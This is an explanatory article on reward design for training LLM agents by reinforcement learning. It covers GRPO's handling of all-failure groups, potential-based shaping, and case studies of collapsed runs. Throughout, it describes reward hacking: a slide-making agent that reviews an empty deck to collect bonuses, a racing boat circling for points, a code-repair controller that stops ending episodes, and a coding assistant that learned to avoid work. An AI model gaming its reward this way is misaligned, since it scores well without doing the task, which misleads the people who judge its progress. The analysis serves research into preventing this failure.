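# Reward design as the bottleneck in training AI agents by reinforcement learning

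## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a second program or a person scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since about 2024, developers have used this method on large language models that work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a search engine, a web browser or a command line. Reward design means deciding what earns a reward and how much. Many people who train agents think it now limits the results more than the size of the model or the choice of learning algorithm does. Some of them mean a point that a few lines of algebra can prove, while others mean a sweeping statement about the whole field. Telling the two apart requires understanding how a reward acts on a model.

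### From an attempt to an update

Fixing a bug in a software repository is a typical training task. The model receives a description of the bug and a list of tools. It writes text that may include a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the output to what the model can read, and the model writes again. *Agentic RL*, Wolfe's guide to current training practice, describes this loop as running until the model signals that it is finished, a check shows that the problem is solved, or the model reaches a step limit. The complete attempt is called a trajectory. A grader, often called a verifier or judge in papers, then turns the trajectory into a reward. For the bug, the grader can run the repository's tests and return 1 if they all pass and 0 if they do not.

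This kind of many-step training is called agentic reinforcement learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the older practice, in which the episode ends after the model gives one response. The paper's general reward formula gives an agent one amount for completing the task, smaller amounts for progress at particular steps, and zero otherwise. An outcome reward uses only the amount for completing the task, while a milestone reward also gives partial credit along the way. Adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping.

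The model in training is the policy, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The most common algorithm for updating it is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy attempts the same task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment so that the attempts cannot disturb one another. GRPO then gives attempt *i*, with reward r_i, an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

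Suppose two of eight attempts at the bug pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65 and that of each failure −0.38, so the update reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer.

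The update raises the probability of the text that the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the other attempts. Tool outputs normally do not count, since the model did not write them. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) explains a safeguard that GRPO borrows from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The safeguard caps how far one update can shift the probability of any piece of text, typically at around 20%. The updated policy then produces the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

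The formula uses only differences within the group, and it rescales them, so rewards of 0 and 10 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, or 0 and 0.2. If seven attempts earn nothing and one earns 0.2 in partial credit for opening the right file, that one gets +2.65, the same as if it had fixed the bug. When no other attempt in the group scores, GRPO therefore gives a milestone reward meant as a small hint the same weight as full success.

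### When every attempt earns the same reward

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.) The update is a sum in which each advantage multiplies the change that would make its attempt more likely, so the update is also zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof, which also covers eight successes. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts whose attempts all receive the same reward "zero-variance prompts". All-failure is the worse case because the policy has yet to learn the task and the reward gives it no information about how to improve, whereas it has little left to learn from a task it always solves.

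How often this happens depends on the policy's success rate p and the group size G. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With a 1% success rate and eight attempts, that is 0.99^8, or about 92%.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 18.5% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 28% |
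| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Share of groups in which every attempt fails*

The difficulty fades quickly once a policy has some competence. *I-SDPO* (2026) applies the same formula to groups of sixteen and finds that 2.8% of groups contain only failures at a success rate of 20%, and 0.33% at a rate of 30%. A model that rarely earns a reward learns more slowly, but it cannot learn at all if the reward never comes. In one of Verma's runs, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 updates because the model could not do the task at all. In another, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on hard competition mathematics, and 70% of the updates showed zero reward. Verma's team was ready to stop that run too, until they saw that the model was learning steadily from the remaining 30%.

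Switching to PPO does not avoid the problem, even though PPO does not compare attempts within a group. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect from a given situation, and the advantage is roughly the reward obtained minus this prediction. The prediction serves as a baseline, b, which reduces the variance of the estimate, as Zhang and colleagues note, but cannot supply information about which actions are good. The update multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by (reward − b). Averaged over the policy's own actions, the part that contains b equals b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The baseline therefore changes how noisy the update is but not its average direction. If every reward is zero, the critic soon learns to predict zero, and whatever it contributes before then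 reflects its own starting errors.

PPO has one advantage here, because its critic carries information from one batch to the next. Suppose the critic, trained on earlier attempts, estimates a value of 0.25 for a certain task, and all eight attempts in a new batch fail. GRPO discards the batch, while PPO lowers the probability of all eight attempts because they scored below the estimate. But the critic could only have learned that estimate if some earlier attempt had succeeded.

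An experiment in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) supports this. On a task that the starting model never solved, four methods all ended with a success rate of zero. Two of them, VinePPO and a scheme of "progress rewards", estimate the value of intermediate steps by running many extra attempts from each step, and they failed despite getting about five times as much training as the others. Despite their name, the progress rewards were calculated from the same outcome reward, so where no continuation succeeded, every step had an estimated value of zero. In a second setting, where the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time, every algorithm solved the task. The choice of algorithm did affect speed there, as VinePPO needed fewer updates than a GRPO variant.

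Larger groups help in the middle of the table but not at the bottom. For small p, the chance that a group contains a success is roughly G × p, so doubling the group size nearly doubles the share of usable groups. The number of successes per attempt stays the same, however. At a 1% success rate, 64 attempts yield 0.64 successes on average, whether they form one group or eight. Filtering drops the unanimous groups and samples others in their place, which keeps every update full of usable comparisons but requires more attempts. At a 1% success rate with groups of eight, the trainer must run about thirteen groups, or 104 attempts, for each one it can use. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that a higher share of all-failure problems was correlated with lower performance across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants. This doesn't establish that all-failure problems lower performance, because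 a policy that is weak for any other reason would also fail more often.

Algorithms can make other minor adjustments. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) subtracts 0.5 from every advantage in an all-failure group, which pushes the policy away from what it just did without indicating what to try instead. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that a task with no correct attempt contributes nothing under any of four algorithms, including its own. But its algorithm gives more weight to hard tasks that the policy occasionally solves, and over training this left fewer tasks without any success than GRPO did. An algorithm can therefore influence how soon a task starts to yield rewards, provided that some attempts succeed.

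### Four ways a reward can be wrong

The reward is meant to measure the intended outcome, which is what the designer wants done. This measurement can fail in several ways that require different fixes.

**The reward almost never arrives.** In the case just described, the reward may be accurate. For example, a test suite that returns 1 only for a complete fix measures what the designer wants. But nearly all the attempts the policy can currently make score 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

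**The reward favors the wrong behavior.** Verma describes a common setup in which a model gets a small reward for formatting its answer correctly and a larger one for getting it right. When the problems are too hard, the model can only get the formatting reward. It learns to format perfectly, so its reward rises while its accuracy stays near zero. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without achieving the intended outcome.

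**The grader can make errors.** A grader that compares answers as strings will reject "1/2" where the answer key has "0.5", which is a false negative. A grader that takes the last number in a text as the answer may accept a wrong solution that happens to end on the right number, which is a false positive. The effect of these errors depends on how often they occur and whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

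**The reward omits a penalty for unnecessary actions.** If two attempts fix the same bug, one with five tool calls and one with fifty, both earn a reward of 1 and get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the shorter one. An agent can even fall back on an action that changes nothing if the reward doesn't penalize it, as a slide-making agent did with status checks in *Learning to Present* (2026).

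The four can occur together, and fixing one may cause another. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, says a reward should be aligned with the task, learnable, and tamper-proof, and tabulates how these requirements conflict. A reward of 0 or 1 at the end is aligned and hard to hack but hard to learn from, while step-by-step rewards are easy to learn from but tend to distort the agent's behaviour.

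The damage also varies in degree. Performance on the intended outcome may improve more slowly than it otherwise would (a delay), stop improving (a plateau), or fall towards zero (a collapse). The reward curve alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because a policy that is hacking its reward produces a rising curve while its performance on the intended outcome collapses.

### Three claims of different strength

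"The reward is the bottleneck" can mean at least three things.

The narrow claim is that some rewards leave any learner nothing to learn. The argument above proves this for a reward that never varies, provided the learner has no other source of information about the task. Human demonstrations would be such a source, and so would a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which Roitman lists as a separate reward type. The narrow claim is therefore true, but it doesn't establish how many real training runs meet these conditions.

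The practical claim is that changing the reward often improves an agent more than changing the model or the algorithm. Experiments can test this, but the result depends heavily on which changes are compared. Replacing a broken reward with a sound one will probably help more than replacing GRPO with a similar algorithm, but refining a reward that already works may well help less than using a model ten times the size. Unless a comparison states how large and how expensive each change was, it can support almost any conclusion.

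The general claim is that the reward limits agent training in general, so better models and algorithms help little until the reward improves. Examples of faulty rewards cannot establish this claim, however numerous or striking they are, but a single well-controlled case in which a new model or algorithm gets stalled training to improve again, with the reward unchanged, is evidence against it.

### Who argues for it, and who names another bottleneck

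The best-known argument comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei. In 2025 Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observed that many tasks are far easier to check than to do, sudoku being the obvious example, and proposed a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability has five conditions in this account:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
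2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Solutions to one problem can be ranked by how good they are, and not only passed or failed.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and that AI has so far solved most of them. Wei also notes that a benchmark that failed those conditions would be unlikely to become popular, which weakens the evidence because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. On the fifth condition, Wei says that averaging over many examples can turn pass-or-fail marks into a continuous score. This works for measuring a model, but it does not help GRPO with a hard task when all eight scores are zero, because their average is also zero. The law also predicts success only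 on tasks that are "possible to solve", so the model could still be the limit.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case that November in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. Karpathy calls verifiability the feature that best predicts what AI can learn to do well. For him, the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable by some automatic process. Only the last condition concerns the reward itself, since the first two concern how much practice a model can get.

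Practitioners state the claim more bluntly. Roitman calls reward design "the hardest part of environment engineering". *The Reward Model is the Bottleneck* (udit01, 2026) warns that a learned grader can degrade unnoticed and make the rest of the training process fail. Verma writes that the problem with all-failure groups is "the reward, not the algorithm". These claims come from experience, in Verma's case on one or a few graphics processors, and such experience rarely includes a run in which someone kept the reward and changed something else. Verma's own remedy for the 156 empty updates was to start with an easier task and gradually increase the difficulty. The model had earned no reward because of the combination of the task, the grader and its own abilities, and changing the task was enough to fix the problem.

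Other papers locate the bottleneck elsewhere. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, calls credit assignment, or working out which actions in a trajectory caused its result, the "core bottleneck". GRPO assigns the same advantage to everything the model wrote in an attempt. This is crude but workable for a school mathematics problem of 500 tokens (word fragments). But an agent may take more than a hundred turns and read or write several hundred thousand tokens. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) also criticizes updates that weight all tokens equally, and reports that a different weighting made learning better and more stable in four environments with similar compute.

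Credit assignment and reward design overlap because a milestone reward can show which step deserved credit. Zhang treats methods that redistribute credit for an outcome as core to credit assignment, and reward shaping as a related topic. By this distinction, redistributing a fixed outcome reward changes the algorithm, while adding rewards for new milestones changes the reward.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments, and they describe the supply of good environments and tasks as "a key bottleneck". Tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and the hard part is making many of them without losing quality. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At lower success rates, every attempt in a group is more likely to fail, and a group with identical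 rewards gives no signal in group-based training. The interviewees' most consistent quality concern was resistance to reward hacking. Because tasks in this market come with their graders, a shortage of good environments is in part a shortage of good rewards.

The most direct quantitative challenge is *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which fitted power laws to training results in 21 settings. In all of them, the variety of environments mattered more than the number of tasks or trajectories. For Llama-3.1-8B, the exponents were 0.36 for environments, 0.23 for tasks and 0.09 for trajectories. PPO and GRPO gave similar exponents. Switching from an outcome reward to a denser one had the same effect as using 1.4 to 2.1 times as many trajectories, and it left the exponents for environments and tasks unchanged. With an exponent of 0.09, doubling the trajectories changes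 the fitted quantity by a factor of only about 1.06, compared with 1.28 for doubling the environments. These results are evidence against the general claim and a reason for caution about the practical one. They do not bear on the narrow claim, because the outcome reward in these experiments evidently arrived often enough for the models to learn.

Less evidence supports the idea that the algorithm is usually decisive. Wolfe reports mostly modest differences between algorithms, with some exceptions. In one, a better algorithm helped a small model outperform one more than twice its size. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* organises its investigation around data, algorithm and reasoning mode, with no separate heading for the reward.

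### One change at a time

An informative test of whether reward design is the bottleneck varies the reward, the model or the algorithm and holds the other two fixed. Practitioners' accounts cannot settle the question, because people who fix a stalled run usually change several things at once. The reward includes the grader and the rule that converts its findings into a score. The model includes its size and prior training. The algorithm covers everything between the score and the model update, such as group size, filtering and credit assignment.

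The rest of the set-up has to stay fixed as well. In one of Verma's runs on a small arithmetic puzzle, the reward appeared not to work because a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt before the answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 brought the reward to 2.96 out of about 3, without improving the grader, model or algorithm. Two runs with different rewards also have reward curves on different scales, so comparing them requires the same independent measure of the intended outcome for both.

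If a new reward ends a plateau in a clean experiment, we can conclude only that the old reward was limiting that model and algorithm. A stronger model might also have ended the plateau. Under the same reward, raising a model's success rate from 1% to 10% cuts the share of groups in which all eight attempts fail from 92% to 43%. To show that the reward alone was the obstacle, an experimenter has to keep the faulty reward, change the model and the algorithm in turn, and find that the plateau remains.

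## A slide-making agent that was paid for reviewing an empty deck

In March 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a small language model to make slide presentations. After 200 updates the model finished nearly every deck it started, but after 300 it finished none, even though its average training reward had gone up. The reward function, starting model and algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the run is useful for examining how much of a collapse a faulty reward can explain.

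### The task and its reward

The agent receives a business brief that sets the topic, the audience and the number of slides. It has 14 tools and up to 35 turns to research the topic, plan the deck and write the slides as web pages. One of the tools, `review_deck`, reports on the state of the deck without changing it. The team trained the agent's model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, using GRPO in groups of only two attempts.

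A deck's quality score runs from 0 to 1 and combines six measures. Some are automatic checks, such as whether the slides render. Others come from language models, one of which tries to reconstruct the original brief from the finished slides. The reward for a turn is the change in this score plus a small amount for the action itself:

reward = (quality after − quality before) + 0.01 if the action succeeded, or − 0.02 if it failed

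Training added two much larger penalties, 2 for an output that the software could not read as a tool call and 1 for a call that failed when executed. The researchers wanted the model to learn first to write valid calls, then to write calls that work, and finally to make good slides.

| Updates | Average training reward | Decks finished at the end | Quality at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 70.8% | 0.544 |
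| 150–199 | −0.655 | 95.8% | 0.724 |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | 0% | 0 |
| 500–1,000 | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0% | 0 |

*Training reward and test results on 48 briefs*

At update 300, the agent took two useful actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. At update 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The reward curve rose throughout this collapse, although the researchers had advised using it to judge progress because the loss (the quantity that the algorithm minimises) barely moves in this kind of training. The other sign they recommended, the share of finished decks, did reveal the problem. Tests also showed that the spread of rewards around update 300 came from leftover behaviour of the original model, which the researchers had mistaken for healthy variety.

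Even the good checkpoint only weakly supports the idea that rewards matter more than models. Training raised quality by 0.18, but Llama 4 Scout, a larger model the team didn't train, scored 0.779 on the same briefs, 0.235 above the starting model. GPT OSS 120B, larger still, scored only 0.249 because it often got the format of tool calls wrong. These models differ in much more than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but here choosing another model could help more than the training did.

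### Which extra rewards are safe

The researchers defended their step reward by appealing to a theorem about reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential, Φ, which is any function that gives each state of the task a number. The designer can safely add this reward for moving from state s to state s′:

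F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the added reward is simply the rise or fall in potential. Over three steps the additions come to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the attempt started and ended. Over N steps with discounting, it is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). An agent gains nothing by going round in a circle, because the penalty when Φ falls cancels the reward it got when Φ rose.

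The agent doesn't control its starting state, so Φ(s₀) cannot affect its choices, but the potential of the final state can. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards for reaching them are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the ending with no real reward gets the higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends fixes this, because the shaping then adds a total of −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

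A second proof considers one action at a time. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, shows that shaping changes the long-run value of taking action a in state s from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in that state loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The slides also give an example without a potential, in which an agent on a bicycle loses 1 for every move and gets 100 for reaching a goal on the right. If the designer adds 3 for each move to the right, going right and then back left earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. With no limit on the number of moves, the agent does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move left, as a potential requires, the round trip earns −2. Such looping happened in practice in 1998, when a simulated cyclist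 rewarded for heading towards its goal rode in circles near the start. Agents in key-and-door puzzles have also walked in circles to collect step bonuses.

### Why the theorem does not cover the bonus

The quality part of the slide reward passes this test. If every deck starts empty with a quality of 0, the changes in quality add up to the quality of the final deck. Rewarding each turn's change therefore ranks complete attempts exactly as a single reward at the end would. This is consistent with the rule about endings, because the final quality that remains in the total is the outcome the designer wants to reward, and the turn-by-turn rewards only give the agent credit for it earlier.

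The bonus of 0.01 fails the test because a review doesn't change the deck, so the potential is the same before and after and the difference is 0. Adding a count of successful actions to the state, with a potential of 0.01 for each, would not make the bonus pass. Each review would then raise the potential by 0.01, but the potential must return to zero when the attempt ends. After 35 reviews the agent would have to give back the whole 0.35, and the slide reward has no such deduction. Ng and colleagues proved that any addition that is not a difference of potentials may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task, though such a bonus can still be too small to do harm.

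Thirty-five reviews of an empty deck earn 35 × 0.01 = 0.35. A deck of average quality from the good checkpoint earns more than twice as much, with 0.724 for quality alone and about 0.22 more if all of its roughly 22 actions succeed. The bonus slightly distorts the best policy, since an agent that has built a deck could use its spare turns on reviews for another 0.13 or so, but the best policy still makes slides. The review loop was a local trap, a policy that small changes make worse even though a very different policy would score higher.

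### Why the trap was attractive

The penalties explain the attraction of reviewing better than the bonus does. Suppose that training scores each call separately and that the agent can either review the deck or try to add a slide. A typical deck had seven slides and a quality of 0.724, so each slide adds about 0.10. With the 0.01 bonus, a successful attempt brings about 0.11, while a failed one brings a reward of −1. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is 0.11p − (1 − p). A review always brings 0.01, so adding a slide has the higher expected reward only if p is above 91%.

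Without the bonus, that threshold still rounds to 91%. Replacing the training penalty of 1 with the environment's ordinary penalty of 0.02 lowers it to 23%. Whether working is worth the risk for an agent that still makes mistakes therefore depends on the size of the penalty.

Even at its best, between updates 200 and 249, this agent made many mistakes, and its average training reward was −0.593. If the attempts without a penalty scored close to zero, between 30% and 60% of attempts still incurred a penalty of 1 or 2. An agent that only reviewed the deck would have avoided nearly all of these penalties. A commercial coding assistant trained on its users' reactions also learned to avoid some of its work.

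The published training log suggests that the bonus may never have reached the learner. The highest average rewards in the log are exactly 0.000. The researchers attribute these to successful reviews, but with the bonus they should have been 0.010. The log lists the lowest and highest rewards for ten stretches of training, and all twenty figures are multiples of one-sixteenth, up to rounding. Averaging sixteen scores of 0, −1 and −2 would give such multiples, whereas bonuses of 0.01 would have produced other fractions. The researchers' reported total of 0.35 comes from testing the finished agent over a whole episode.

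The agent also seems to have missed most of the reward for a finished deck during training. Each attempt was limited to 1,024 tokens, which probably left room for a few calls but not a whole presentation. The comparison between 0.35 and 0.724 applies to a full 35-turn episode, but in training the agent was mostly choosing between a safe call and a risky one.

### Three suspected causes and one long run

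The researchers attribute the collapse to the success bonus, the lack of a KL penalty, and the groups of two. All three were present in their only long run, and they never changed one while keeping the others. A shorter run on three example presentations didn't collapse, but it can't help separate the causes because it stopped at update 200, before the point where the long run collapsed.

A KL penalty reduces the training objective by an amount that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the starting model's. The team set this penalty to zero. GRPO caps each update, but many small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change. Since the starting model finished 70.8% of decks, a strong enough KL penalty would almost certainly have kept the completion rate from falling to zero. The reward would still be at fault, because it would still favour the loop and the penalty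 would only be holding the policy back from it.

On a simplified calculation, groups of two made the large penalties less harmful, so the case against them is weaker than it looks. With two attempts, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are, so the size of the penalty matters only in deciding which scores higher. When one attempt is a review and the other a new slide, the slide wins more often than not once p passes 50%. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the rewards, which would move the threshold back towards 91%. But groups of two also discarded information about how much better a good slide is than a mediocre one, and two reviews in the same group tie, so they produce no update that could lead the policy out of the loop.

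In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* criticised treating reward hacking purely as a fault in the specification. The company, which trains models by reinforcement learning, considers that view partly true but of little practical use, because the only advice that follows from it is to "make your rewards better". It proposes also studying the dynamics of training. The slide run fits this proposal, because the same reward produced a useful agent at update 200 and a useless one at 300. Rerunning it with smaller penalties, a deduction for reviews, or a KL penalty, one change at a time, would show how much each factor contributed to the failure. The slide agent's developers list larger groups, a KL penalty and lower returns for status checks as future work.

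### Two simpler loops

The best-known case of an agent going in circles to collect reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

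The slide agent's loop earned less than finishing a deck, whereas the boat's loop earned more than finishing the course normally. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) trace the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not based on a potential. They also point out that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. A stronger learner would therefore not fix the boat's behaviour, but it might have escaped the loop in the slide task, because the reward for a whole episode still favoured making slides.

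A student project at Stanford in 2026 provides the controlled comparison that both of these cases lack. The students trained a very small controller network, with 6,729 parameters, to direct Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as it repaired faulty Python programs. They did not train the language model itself. At each of up to 20 steps, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a test, running the tests or ending the episode. The students trained the controller with PPO under three rewards, using five random seeds for each. The tasks and network design were the same throughout.

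| Reward | Test problems solved | Language-model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for ending with all tests passing | 73.6% | 4.84 |
| The same, minus a charge for computing costs | 78.2% | 3.42 |
| The same as the first, plus eight shaping terms | 0% | 9.04 |
| No training, random actions | 48.3% | 3.17 |

*Results of the Stanford code-repair study*

The shaping terms were meant to encourage careful checking. They gave 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each new valid test and 0.10 for a test that caught an existing bug, with small penalties for habits such as repeating an action. Four of the five controllers solved 80–90% of a smaller set of test problems around the ninth update, but all five solved none by the twenty-ninth. By the end of training, they spent 31% of their steps running tests, compared with 8% under the reward with a cost penalty. They chose to end the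 episode on only 4% of steps, compared with 19%, although ending it was the only way to earn the main reward.

Since the students changed only the reward, the comparison shows that the eight terms together caused the collapse for this controller and this algorithm, but not which term was responsible. The students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, and the collapse happened anyway. Another loophole remained because the controller received 0.05 for every failing test it fixed but no penalty when an edit made more tests fail, so it could in principle collect reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code. A potential that fell by 0.05 for each failing test would have given the same reward for fixes and an equal penalty for new failures.

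The collapsed controllers were probably not following the best policy under their reward either. They could have collected bonuses for 19 steps and ended the episode on the last step, which would have added 1 to their reward whenever the code passed. Each controller trained for only about 4,000 steps, and the students did not test whether longer training would have led it to that policy. The sound rewards also achieved little here. A single call to the untrained language model solved 79.3% of the problems, slightly more than the best controller solved with more than three calls.

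## Key-and-door puzzles: one learner trained under many rewards

In the code-repair experiment, changing the reward made a working agent useless. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) mostly tried the reverse, starting with rewards under which agents often learned almost nothing and looking for better ones. They trained every agent with PPO and tried five kinds of reward on 13 tasks.

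### The puzzle and its rewards

In the central task, DoorKey, a wall with a locked door divides a small grid into two rooms. The agent must find a key, open the door and reach a goal square on the other side. It sees only a 7×7 patch of cells and has seven actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking something up. The policy is an ordinary neural network that starts with no knowledge of the task. The puzzle's own reward, the bare reward, is an outcome reward for reaching the goal.

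The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote some of the other rewards. It read a description of the task and produced a short program that added bonuses to the bare reward. In one version of the experiment, the team used the first program unchanged. In another, they trained a trial agent for 500 episodes, showed the language model the results with a diagnosis of likely faults, and asked for a revision, up to three times. Full training then took 3,000 episodes.

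| Task | Bare reward | Written in one go | Revised | Hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Key and door, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava field | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Door behind an obstacle | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
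| Six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

*Success in the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs*

On the 8×8 puzzle, changing the reward took agents from failure to near-perfect success, while extra training barely helped. When the team trained agents on the bare reward for 4,500 episodes, to match the revised version's total including trials, success rose only to 4.7%. The same bare reward was enough on the 5×5 grid, because an agent moving at random in a small space will sometimes complete the whole sequence by accident. On the larger grid it rarely does, so the bare reward, though just as accurate, arrives too rarely for the agent to learn from it.

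The team also tried Random Network Distillation, a bonus that requires no knowledge of the puzzle. One network learns to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights never change. The predictions are worst in unfamiliar situations, so the prediction error can serve as a bonus for exploring. At bonus strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, success rates on the 8×8 puzzle were 0.9%, 0.0% and 0.4%. The weakest bonus worked on the 5×5 puzzle, but the stronger two cut success there to 15% or less.

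Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, got a different result with other settings, training PPO agents on the same 8×8 puzzle for about 2 million steps each. With the bare reward, 8 of 20 runs solved it, and 17 did with a different exploration bonus that rewarded novelty within an episode. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which change helped, but the low 2.3% success rate clearly reflects the learner's settings as well as the bare reward.

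### A reward for walking

One reward that Haiku wrote in one go gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding, because small rewards on every step add up until they mask the reward for finishing the task.

A reward of 0.02 per step forward can make circling compete with reaching the goal. MiniGrid, the software behind these puzzles, gives at most 1 for reaching the goal, which also ends the episode and so stops the smaller rewards. The learner discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so receiving 0.02 at every step forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. An agent going round the smallest possible square has to turn after each step forward, which halves the value to 1. A wider loop needs fewer turns and is worth more. Under potential-based shaping,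 penalties along the loop would have cancelled the rewards.

Success of 5% is slightly better than the 2.3% under the bare reward, but the walking bonus only replaced one plateau with another.

Another run shows how revising the reward could repair such a fault. Haiku's first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, once each, plus 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The trial agent succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku then removed the per-step reward for holding the key, and success rose to 67% and 78% in the next two trials. The final version kept the one-off bonuses and added a penalty for going 60 steps without progress, and the fully trained agent succeeded 99% of the time. One-off bonuses can still change which policy is best, but an agent cannot collect them repeatedly.

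### What the 96% measures

On the 8×8 puzzle, the rewards written in one go tended either to work almost perfectly or to fail. Their success rates had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 52 for ten results with that average. This spread could come from differences between the rewards or from luck in training. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues paired each of five of Haiku's rewards with each of five random seeds and trained an agent on all 25 combinations. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights.

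Picture the 25 results as a grid with a row for each reward and a column for each seed. If only the reward matters, the row averages differ and the column averages do not. The residual is the variation that neither rows nor columns explain. It includes chance and any tendency of a reward to work only with certain seeds. The estimated variance due to the reward is

(mean square between rewards − residual mean square) / 5

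The mean square between rewards is five times the variance of the row averages, because each average covers five runs. Subtracting the residual removes the differences between rows that chance alone would produce, and dividing by 5 then gives the variance due to the reward. The same calculation for columns gives the variance due to the seed. The team counted negative estimates as zero. Each share is one of these variances divided by their total.

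| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| Key in a corridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Robot arm reaching for a target | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| One-legged hopping robot | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

*Estimated shares of the variation in results, with 95% intervals*

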